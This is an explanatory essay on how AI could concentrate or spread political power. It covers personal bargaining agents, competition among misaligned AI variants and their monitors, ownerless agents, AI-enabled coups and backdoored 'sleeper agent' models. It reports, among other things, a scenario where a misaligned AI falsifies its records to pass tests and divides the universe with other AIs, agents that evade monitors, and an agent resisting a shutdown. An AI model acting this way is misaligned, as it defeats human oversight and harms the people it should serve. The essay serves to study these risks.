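Nobody could enforce the law against a single AI system or owner that was stronger than everyone else. Distributed control, where many people, firms or states each control capable AI, might prevent such dominance. A company that broke the law would then face agents working for its rivals, its customers and the courts. In the most hopeful version, every citizen would also have an agent to bargain, read draft laws and watch officials on their behalf.

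Even if AI systems and their owners restrained one another, ordinary people might gain no influence. In 1215 England's barons forced King John to accept limits on his rule in Magna Carta, but the charter did little for the unfree peasants who worked the barons' land.

### An agent for every citizen

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who harm one another could settle the matter privately if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a delivery company saves $4 a day by sending a diesel truck down a residential street, and the fumes cost each of 20 households 30 cents, or $6 in all. If the households have a right to clean air, the company would have to pay them at least $6 to use the street, so it sends the truck another way. If the company has a right to use the street, the households could pay it $5 to do the same. The truck takes the detour in both cases. But if the company has the right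 and each household must spend a dollar's worth of time on the deal, negotiating would cost $20 to prevent $6 of harm, so the truck keeps using the street.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of that cost. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his account, an agent whose owner has a child with asthma would quote passing trucks a higher price, and would drop the price for a neighbour on her way to hospital. Each person's agent would have equal weight on questions that money would not settle, such as a neighbourhood's character. Citizens could also take part in policy between elections by letting their agents deliberate for them.

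Agents would also make it easier for people to organise. A factory's owners can ignore 10,000 residents if each would have to give up an evening to object, but the residents' agents could form a coalition at once and name a single price. Mohseni gives a formal reason why this could matter. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that controls the whole supply can hold out for more. Personal agents could therefore restore leverage to people who lost it because they were easy to replace, but not to people whose cooperation nobody needs.

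In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes more everyday tasks. An agent could follow school board meetings and flag decisions that affect its owner, comment on proposed regulations, claim unused benefits and track what a representative does between elections. Few voters have time for this, which leaves politicians free to serve themselves or special interests. Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that more newspaper coverage in the United States made voters better informed and legislators work harder. But those legislators could lose their seats, and better information would do much less against a ruler who didn't depend on votes.

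Krier accepts part of this objection. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state, so a ruler can promise to respect the agents' bargains and then break that promise. He hopes that public records of every deal would make theft harder to hide and that automated audits would expose corruption, but both would help only if somebody could still punish the ruler. Krier also relies on democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights, and on the state to stop anyone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because such a person has no interest in bargaining. His system therefore depends on a state that still answers to voters. Yet he expects the state to become leaner and gradually more automated, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this change would make it stop answering to voters.

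Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a "virtual agent economy" in which agents trade with one another too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee directly. In later work on "distributional safety", Tomašev, Krier and others argue that very general abilities may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, so a developer who tested each agent separately could miss them. They propose confining agents to controlled markets with reputation systems, audits and limited access to the outside economy.

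The research organisation RAND has published an argument that a distributed superintelligence already exists because millions of models and agents can together do things that no single model can. This is a looser meaning of "superintelligence" than an agent that outperforms the best humans. But if groups of agents have abilities that their members lack, inspectors have to examine the groups as well as their members.

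### Copying a rival's strategy

Agents that serve people would have to keep up with agents that do not. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano suggests that they could if people with equally capable aligned AI can copy whatever unaligned AI systems do to gain influence, such as building factories or buying land. If people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned systems control 1%, people should then keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that she need not lose because she could adopt any winning strategy her opponent has. Christiano presents the idea as an assumption for use in other arguments and discusses how it could fail.

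Even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, copying rivals' strategies protects only the share of resources each person starts with. Someone with no capital and no capable AI has no means of copying a rival's strategy. If a hundred people owned nearly everything, strategy-stealing would help them keep it.

People also have living costs. Suppose they own 90% of all capital and unaligned AI systems own 10%. The AI systems reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 20% a year, while people's spending reduces their growth to 15%. People's share would fall to about 52% after 50 years and about 11% after a century. They would lose much less if they kept their spending constant as they grew richer, but competition would still favour owners who spent nothing on human needs.

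Christiano also worries that people may hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. In the discussion of his essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that an AI that goes along with its owner's mistakes will lose to one that has no owner to obey. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection. For example, an owner would really want to make money and stay in control of her company, and the AI could work out how. This makes the AI more competitive, but the owner may no longer understand what it is doing for her, so she could grow richer while losing the ability to tell whether she was still in control.

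Copying a rival also works less well when both sides can lose. Dai shows this with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A values her own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2, and ruin for both at 0. B values his own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0. A moves first, and each player can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives that player a 60% chance of victory and carries a 40% chance of ruin for both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

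| Choice | Value to A, who moves first | Value to B, if A passes |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will press | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Surrender | 2 | 0 |

A and B have the same button, and A moves first. She surrenders because she foresees that B will press it if he gets the chance. She loses because she cares more than B about avoiding ruin. People could be in A's position when they face AI systems, because people need a habitable planet and those systems don't.

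### Competition that nobody steers

Competition could reduce people's influence even if every agent obeyed its owner. In a 2021 essay on how a world with many AI systems could fail, Andrew Critch described one way this might happen. In his story, companies gradually automate their management. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another, because firms with human managers slow them down. Boards that want to keep people in charge lose business to more automated competitors. Eventually the network of firms uses up resources that people need to survive, and nobody can stop it. Shutting down any one company would not help, because another would take its place.

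The story is invented, and regulators sometimes prevent this kind of race. A factory that dumps its waste in a river has lower costs than one that treats it, but inspectors can close the polluter before it drives the cleaner factory out of business. Critch's outcome requires that no authority can do the same to automated firms. Spreading control more widely could make such an authority harder to create. Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues that a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers could agree to stop a harmful race. Thousands of independent owners would find it much harder to agree.

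The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered worlds with many AI powers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is limited, and property rights are strong. Wages then end up near the price of the substitutes, as in Restrepo's model, and Bostrom says they could be too low to live on.

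Bostrom also argues that if every new digital mind receives resources from a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will make up a growing part of the population, until there is barely enough for each. This would happen much faster than in a human population because a program can copy itself in moments. A commenter on the summary pointed out that settling space would only delay it, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between years 10 and 100, that volume could grow a thousandfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^27. Bostrom proposes making whoever creates a new mind pay for its upkeep, which would require an authority able to enforce the rule against owners who would gain by breaking it.

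### Rivals with common interests

Competing AI systems might still have more in common with each other than with people. They would all need computing power and electricity, but not farmland or clean air. Two such systems could settle a dispute with a deal that suits them both and leaves people worse off.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines such a deal in a variation on the AI 2027 scenario, with three American companies competing closely. One company's model, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a rival's model, Elara-3, is aligned with its developers. The American government orders the two to test each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to its rival's most suspicious behaviour. The results look ambiguous to human experts, but they count against Agent-4 strongly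 enough for the president to shut it down. By then, copies of Agent-4 have reached China and joined forces with the leading Chinese model.

Agent-4 then offers itself to other governments, and more than a dozen begin to use it. The two misaligned systems gain control of weapons in several countries. They estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, but a war would kill so many people that Elara-3 prefers to negotiate. The three systems agree that the Chinese model will receive half of the universe beyond Earth and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The misaligned systems get more than their strength would justify for the same reason that B wins Dai's game.

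Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts it. The public and most of the world's leaders hear only about an arms control treaty. People survive and eventually grow rich, but hardly anyone has a say in how the universe is divided.

This is a scenario, not evidence, and its author chose the branch in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on it, finds its events a bit too fast and too optimistic. Its commentary is more useful than its plot for judging whether rivalry helps. Aligned systems would have an advantage because they could tell the truth about themselves and people would support them. Misaligned systems could break laws, deceive, and attack wherever attack is easier than defence, without waiting for anyone's approval. Competition would also push companies to spend less on safety, but it would lead them to release powerful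 models sooner, which would give the public earlier warning of what the models can do. In the scenario, four deaths in a hospital lead to much stricter oversight.

### When misaligned variants spread

In an extension of his model, Mohseni asks which kinds of AI would become more common if different variants competed. An aligned variant leaves a share of resources, x_a, to humans. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors may catch it. If they catch it with probability q and then take away a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources, its expected penalty is σq. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, which is 1 − x_a for the aligned variant and 1 − σq for the misaligned one. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

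σq < x_a

Misaligned variants spread if their expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to humans. The penalty can be any loss, such as losing customers or being retired by the developer.

Suppose now that the monitors are themselves members of the AI population and that misaligned monitors report nothing. If z is the misaligned fraction of the population, the probability of detection falls from its initial value, q₀, to q₀(1 − z). The penalty then equals x_a at

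z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

Misaligned variants die out if their share of the population is below a tipping point and take over if it is above. For example, suppose aligned variants leave humans a share of 0.1. At first, monitors catch half of all misaligned variants and take half the resources of those they catch, so the expected penalty is 0.25. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, or 60% of the population.

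| Misaligned fraction | Expected penalty | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep | Misaligned fraction then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | falls |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 | falls |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | stays the same |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | rises |

If the monitors came from outside the population, the penalty would stay at 0.25, and misaligned variants would decline even if they made up 99% of the population.

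The tipping point can also drop, from 60% to 20%, if agents become better at hiding and the initial penalty falls to 0.125. A population that was 30% misaligned would then go from recovering to getting worse, even if no new misaligned agents arrived. If the penalty falls below 0.1, a single misaligned variant can spread.

Mohseni also simulates a mixed population while AI capability rises from 1 to 1,000. Four-fifths of the population begins with an alignment of at least 0.99, and only 1% begins with none. Only the highly aligned variants monitor the others, and they detect less as capability grows. Average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level at a capability of about 180 if the mix of variants stays fixed, about 110 if selection is slow, and about 7 if selection is fast. These figures depend on the settings he chose, but they show how much selection could matter in a population that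 looks almost entirely safe at the start.

One generous AI would not be enough to protect people. If several systems care about humans to different degrees, each would rather have another system support them. In the model, a system gives people something only after every system that cares more about them has given all it has. Systems that give then grow more slowly than those that don't. If even one system with resources cares too little, people eventually end up no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

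Mohseni acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with natural selection. Developers decide which models to train and copy, as breeders decide which animals to breed, so they could select for alignment. He counts this as a kind of penalty. It would work against an agent that cheated its own developer or customers, but much less well against one that made its owner rich at other people's expense, because neither the owner nor the developer would have a reason to retire it.

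The same reasoning applies to countries. A state that gave a tenth of its AI firms' output to citizens who added nothing to production would grow more slowly than one that gave nothing, and could fall behind unless other countries penalised the less generous state, for instance with tariffs.

### Agents without owners

Personal agents can protect people only if they work for someone. In a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that agents with no human owner are inevitable. He calls them "self-sovereign", a term he borrows from the researcher Dawn Song. She and her co-authors describe an agent that decides for itself what to do, pays for its own computing power, moves copies of itself between providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools as conditions change. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet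 this description, because they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and somebody could have switched them off.

Ball thinks today's best AI systems may already be able to operate without an owner. Customers want agents that can work alone for a long time, and any capable agent with a long task has a reason to preserve its money, computing power and copies. Good alignment at one company would not prevent this, since nobody can impose it on every developer. Some people, a few of them with considerable resources, have told Ball they intend to release ownerless agents deliberately. These are good reasons to expect some attempts, but they don't show that the agents will survive for long or become numerous. Ball is very unsure how many there will be.

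The main constraint on ownerless agents is the cost of computing power. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run. If many agents compete for the same online jobs, they will bid the pay down towards $2, leaving little to spend on making copies. Some would then turn to more profitable work, which Ball expects to include theft and blackmail, for example by searching leaked data for evidence of affairs. How many turn to crime would depend partly on whether law and institutions make honest work pay better. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make contracts and own property could help, but it could also help ownerless agents grow.

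Ownerless agents would weaken several of the restraints in Mohseni's model. No developer could retire them and no court could hold an owner responsible, so only customers, cloud providers, banks, police and other agents could still penalize them. Governments could require cloud companies to identify a responsible person behind every large account, as many already require banks to do. Agents would then look for providers in countries without the rule, so it would need wide international support.

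Ball doesn't think banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would solve the problem. He finds it plausible that people should want more of them for self-defence. This is an argument for distributed control, but anyone who wanted to release an ownerless agent could use the same models. He concludes that people should fight some of these agents and seek a kind of symbiosis with others. Doing either would require institutions that can distinguish between the two kinds of agent.

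### What a useful balance requires

Having many agents adds little safety if they all have the same design. Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If everybody uses one design, there is a 10% chance that every agent is misaligned. With five independent designs, the chance that all of them are misaligned is only 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 41%. Using several designs is therefore safer if the aligned majority can restrain the rest. If each design made up a fifth of the population, one misaligned design would be well below the 60% tipping point in the earlier example. But if a single design could cause a catastrophe alone, for example with a pathogen, using several would make a catastrophe more likely.

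Agents with similar designs would also give similar political advice. Hall reports that AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but not much of the established press. If millions of agents had the same gap in their sources, they could change an election, because they would reach far more voters than one badly informed adviser.

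People also need to own their agents in a way that courts can enforce. At present, the company that runs a model can change the model's behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against that company. Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because customers could easily leave a provider whose agents served someone else. But switching wouldn't help if all providers wanted the same thing. For example, in the imagined country whose voters chose to tax data centres, every provider would lose money if citizens' agents campaigned well for the tax.

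Hall proposes a duty like the one a lawyer owes a client, and technical means of detecting violations. Such a duty would not guarantee good representation. In Hall's experiments, agents expressed different political views after doing repetitive work, and small changes in the wording of a proposal reversed their advice on shareholder votes. Agents he asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and accomplished almost nothing else.

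Access also has to be affordable. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He suggests vouchers for people who cannot pay, modelled on Swedish school vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. The phone comparison may be too optimistic. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, finds that people's results depend on how capable their agents are. If an agent negotiates better with more computing power, a large company can outspend a citizen in every dispute. Vouchers would narrow the gap, but a government could stop funding them if it no longer needed its citizens.

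Finally, monitors must not share the faults of the agents they monitor. Suppose each of five monitors misses 30% of misaligned agents. All five will miss about one misaligned agent in 400 if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they are copies of one model. If half of each monitor's mistakes come from a fault that all five share, they will all still miss about 15%, and adding more monitors will hardly help.

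Existing models don't seem to make errors independently. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This is only indirect evidence about whether models would fail together to report a dangerous agent, but it suggests that buying monitors from several companies would not be enough to make them independent. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population they watch. These could include human inspectors, or simple devices that measure what a data centre's chips are doing. Such monitors would miss much of what a superintelligent agent did, but an agent couldn't disable them just by spreading through the AI population.

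## How control of frontier AI could become control of a country

Obedient AI agents could replace the people whose refusal to follow orders has so far limited rulers. If agents helped a president stay in office after losing an election, monitors that look for disobedience would not flag them, because they would be following instructions. Who gives the orders therefore matters more as developers get better at making AI systems obey.

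### Orders that people can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of his commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and Yoon eventually lost office.

A single refusal does not always stop an order. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Even so, the resignations showed the public that something was wrong, and Nixon left office ten months later.

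The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that somebody will refuse or talk. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses or talks is about 90% for a plot that needs 10 people, but only about 1 in 23,000 for one that needs 1,000. If copies of one model replace those 1,000 people, their decisions are no longer independent, because copies tend to respond to the same order in the same way. The leader then faces something closer to a single 1% risk. The same uniformity can also protect against a coup, since a model that firmly refused to help would refuse in every barracks and ministry that used it.

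Amodei applies the argument to existing dictatorships, which need people to carry out their orders and so can't be more cruel than those people will tolerate. AI could also make a regime last longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a government could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Human officials, by contrast, grow old, change their minds and fall out with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to try to seize power with AI before AI systems try to seize it themselves, because a takeover is easier when the systems are helping somebody who already has power.

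### How a small group could seize a government

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could let a small group take over a state: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A head of state could build a loyal AI workforce openly. Armies already teach soldiers to obey the chain of command, so a demand that military agents obey the president might sound like ordinary discipline. An agent that obeys every order from the president behaves just like one that obeys only lawful orders until the president gives an unlawful order, and by then it may be too late to retrain it. The president wouldn't have to automate the whole army before seizing power. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

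People inside AI companies pose a greater risk of hidden loyalties. An executive or engineer could train a model to behave as expected in normal use but favour one person when it matters. The army might buy the model after it had passed every test. If AI systems were doing most AI research by then, the model could also help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them.

An experiment shows part of this is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty that could support a coup would be much harder to build, because the model would have to recognise situations its trainer never foresaw and hide its purpose from other capable models. Someone without access to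 the training could instead try to hack the military's systems. Hadshar thinks an attacker with a large enough lead in cyber offence might disable many of them at once or turn them against the government.

Exclusive access could make either method easier. Companies use some of their models internally without releasing them. If only a few executives could assign a million superintelligent agents to a private task, they would have more skilled help with strategy, weapons design and hacking than any government. Perhaps none of their colleagues could see what they were doing. Hadshar thinks that with a large enough advantage, they might persuade others to hand over power or secretly build up a military force. She concedes that this is more speculative than an automated coup.

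We can't infer from these mechanisms how often a coup would succeed. According to Hadshar, coups almost never happen in mature democracies. If that is mainly because plotters need many accomplices, AI would remove much of the protection. But it may also be because most politicians and officers in those countries have never considered a coup, and AI would not necessarily change that. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours is not independent support for the report, because she is one of its three authors.

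### Gaining control without a coup

Hadshar's profile adds two ways power could become concentrated while the constitution stays in force. An AI company or a country could become rich enough to bypass other institutions, and people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. If a country started with a quarter and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 25 years. A company that started with 1% would need about 40 years at the same rates. These growth rates are illustrative, and keeping such a lead for decades would be difficult because trade spreads growth to other countries and rivals copy successful technology. A government could also tax or nationalise the company long before it reached 99%. Hadshar therefore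 thinks this route is possible but would probably take a deliberate and well-coordinated effort.

She illustrates the loss of understanding with an invented company, Apex AI. In her story, the American government fears that China will overtake it and puts all AI development under a council of nine officials and executives. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse if he does, and he drops the idea. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but these run on models from the two merging companies and defend it.

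Nobody in the story breaks into a building or cancels an election. But the plot requires that rival developers, foreign governments and independent auditors miss the bias in Apex's systems for years. They miss it because weaker models can't detect what a much stronger one is doing, so this story, too, depends on one company having a large lead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concentrates on tools that a government could use against its own population. Drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Personal AI companions could shape their users' opinions over several years, and an AI strategist could plan how to combine the other tools.

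Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with leading AI companies next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies themselves. He has an interest in this ranking, because he runs an AI company and the chip export controls he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. He admits that AI companies control data centres, train the models and could influence millions of users, but argues that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure and that much of what they would need to build would be illegal. These limits would restrain a company less if its own systems helped to run the state, as in Hadshar's story.

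Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest, because AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches, and because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never provide a clear moment to respond. In any case, nuclear weapons deter foreign governments, so they don't help citizens whose own government has stopped listening to them.

### Who controls what AI needs

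The bargaining model in an earlier section treated humanity as one party. Mohseni also argues that while AI still depended on some human input, such as chips or electricity, the people who controlled a chokepoint would be the ones to keep their leverage. A chokepoint is an input that AI systems need and that one party, or a united group, can withhold.

Suppliers without such control undercut one another. Suppose an AI values maintenance at 100, and any of three towns could provide it. If each town would have 10 without a deal, their bidding drives the price down to 10. If only one town had the necessary skills, it could charge much more.

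The chip industry already has a supplier in this position. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives leverage to ASML and to the governments that can restrict its exports. Dutch voters share in that leverage only as long as their government answers to them, and chip buyers elsewhere have none.

Mohseni works through an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. He calculates how much weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI must give to people's welfare for each group to be at least as well off as it was before AI. For the 5%, a weight of zero is enough until the AI can produce more than 92% of its full output without human help. The other 95% need a weight of 0.81 when the AI can produce half its full output without human help, and 0.96 when it can produce nine-tenths.

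Average welfare can rise even when most people become worse off. At half independence, the average is above its old level once alignment reaches 0.73. If alignment were 0.75, the average would be higher than before even though 95% of people would be worse off.

The size of the gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions, but the result about rival suppliers does not. He assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the 5% and would lose 80% of its former welfare in a conflict, while the 5% would lose 20%. When he gives the majority the same bargaining power and losses as the 5%, it needs no goodwill at half independence either. The towns example explains why easily replaced people bargain badly, but not why they would lose more in a conflict.

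Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling chips and data centres, and Mohseni agrees that this lets humans keep leverage over AI. But he recommends asking who would benefit from that control, as well as whether it makes AI safer. A small group that could switch off every data centre would be secure against the AI, but everybody else would depend on that group.

### Who shapes politics in four cases

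Most of the outcomes these writers fear differ in whether a few people or many control the most capable AI, and in whether AI systems obey their operators.

| | AI follows its operators | AI does not follow its operators |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people control frontier AI** | Those few people. Others have influence only if the few choose to listen or still need them. | The AI systems. The people who nominally command them lose influence too. |
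| **Many people, firms or states control capable AI** | Everyone with capable agents, in proportion to their resources. Ordinary people share in this if they have agents, and a government that must listen. | Several groups of AI systems, which compete or make deals. People have influence only if one of the groups needs them or cares about them. |

A country could move between these cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would also make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the systems with weapons and government computers, and could not easily use other people to monitor them. A coup attempt that a few people controlled at first could therefore end with no human in control. But the commenter also notes that if AI systems seized a country for somebody and then handed it over,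 that would be evidence that alignment was working.

Agents that obey the law don't fit neatly into the table, because they would follow most of their operators' orders but refuse unlawful ones. Influence over politics would then depend largely on who makes and interprets the law.

### How AI researchers rate the dangers

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has asked them about both columns of the table. Its 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

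Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The medians in the 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, were also 5% and 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The higher median for loss of control suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording.

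The survey asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, though the survey did not ask how likely this was. Fewer gave those ratings to a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong.

| Question | What respondents rated | Result in 2023 |
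|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Probability | Median 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Probability | Median 10% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Concern over 30 years | 73% "substantial" or "extreme" |

More researchers were seriously concerned about authoritarian use of AI than about an AI with the wrong goals, but this doesn't mean they expected authoritarian use to do more harm. Someone may be very concerned about a common, moderate harm and also put a 10% probability on a catastrophe. The authoritarian scenario covers both new seizures of power and what dictatorships already do with AI. The respondents were experts in building AI, not in how governments fall, and they answered in 2023, when agents could not yet work alone for hours.

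### Several developers

If several companies have equally capable systems, none of them can easily overpower the rest. A government could get similar protection by buying its military AI from several companies. Suppose four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's agents, and each quarter had its own safeguards. A hidden loyalty in one company's model would then affect only a quarter of the agents, and the rest could resist them.

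This arrangement gives much less protection against a president who has legal authority over all four. Competition can also lead companies to neglect safety, which is one reason some people prefer a single project. Hadshar accepts that a sole developer would have less reason to cut corners, and that fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. But she points out that the race to become the sole developer could be dangerous, because every competitor would know that the losers might never recover.

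Amodei raises a different problem with a balance of power. Several states with powerful AI could deter one another while each repressed its own population. The balance would not help citizens unless they had capable AI of their own or some other leverage over their government.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models could give citizens AI that no company can withdraw or secretly change after release. Their value as a counterweight depends partly on how far they lag behind the best closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by about three months on average, measured by performance on a range of tests.

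The faster the number of AI workers grows, the more a three-month lag matters. If the number grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, a competitor three months behind would have a bit less than half as many workers as the leader. If AI research made this growth four times as fast, the same competitor would have one twenty-fifth as many. Epoch AI's estimate compares released models, so it misses any that companies keep for their own use.

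Sharing models with citizens without also sharing computing power would leave much of the imbalance in place. A person with a good computer might run one capable agent, while a company with the same model could run a million.

The main objection is that open-weight models can't be recalled. Users can remove their safeguards, so a model that could help citizens resist a dictator might also help a terrorist design a pathogen. Hadshar's compromise is to share the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise to give them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. The auditors could then check what the developer and the government were doing with models that nobody else could use, but ordinary people would have influence only through the trusted bodies.

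### Public control

A government could own frontier AI or closely supervise the companies that build it. Unlike a company's chief executive, a government is accountable to voters, and it can act for people who own no shares. But public control would make a takeover by company leaders harder and a takeover by government officials easier, as Hadshar warns. If the state owned all frontier AI and the president could command it, whoever won the presidency would have the means to avoid losing the next election.

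Democracies normally have safeguards against leaders who turn the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens. Amodei thinks such leaders could use AI to get around those safeguards because it takes so few people to operate. He worries about too few "fingers on the button" and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee military AI directly.

Public control therefore helps only if it divides authority. A legislature could set the rules for the government's AI agents, courts could hear complaints about them, and any change to their training could require approval from both the developer and an independent body. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across several democratic countries, so that no single government could control all of them. But each additional approval would slow decisions, and a government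 that feared losing a race with a rival might remove the safeguards as an emergency measure.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train agents to refuse some orders, as the South Korean commander did. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose training agents to obey the law and warn that agents without such training could become perfect henchmen. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to. However, the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War was partly about whether a government would accept limits set by a developer.

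Agents that follow the law would refuse a leader's order to make an illegal arrest, but they would carry out a harmful order that was legal. Amodei doubts that the American constitution would prevent the government from recording every conversation in a public place. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings in the past, but AI could use them to estimate each citizen's loyalty. He therefore supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. A leader with a compliant legislature could also make a harmful order legal before giving it.

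Some of the most dangerous orders come when people disagree about what the law is. After a disputed election, two candidates might both claim to be president, with a court ruling for one and the legislature backing the other. Soldiers have often waited to see what others would do. If millions of agents ran on the same model, they would probably all make the same choice, so how a developer had trained them months earlier could decide who governed. Developers could reduce this risk by training agents to take no military action inside the country until courts had settled the dispute, though this could slow a government's response to a real rebellion.

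An agent that can refuse orders is also harder to correct. If it wrongly concluded that a lawful instruction to shut down was part of a coup, it might resist. A narrow duty to refuse, which let agents stop work but never fight their operators, would limit this danger. It would still deprive a coup of its workforce, as long as the plotters could not quickly retrain the agents or replace them with a model without that duty. Protecting the training process would therefore matter as much as training agents to refuse. Hadshar recommends stronger security inside AI companies for this reason, and audits that look for hidden loyalties.

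### Agreements before anyone knows who will lead

Most of these safeguards need support from people who could gain by removing them. This is another reason to make agreements early, while nobody knows who will have the most powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whoever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

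Such a deal can suit both sides because most countries would value the first part of the world's resources more than the last. Suppose each country values a share of the resources at the square root of that share, so that all of them are worth 1 and a fifth is worth about 0.45. A 20% chance of winning everything is then worth only 0.2 to a country, so it would much rather have a guaranteed fifth.

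Overconfidence could prevent an agreement. In this example, a country that gives itself an 80% chance of winning will accept no less than 64% of the resources, since the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. A rival that agrees about the odds will accept as little as 4%, so many divisions would satisfy both. But if each country gives itself an 80% chance, their minimum demands add up to 128%, and no division would satisfy both.

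The winner would also have to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two countries could build the treaty into their automated armies in a way each could verify, or use AI systems to enforce it. Nobody has built such a system, and each country would have to let the other inspect some of its most secret technology.

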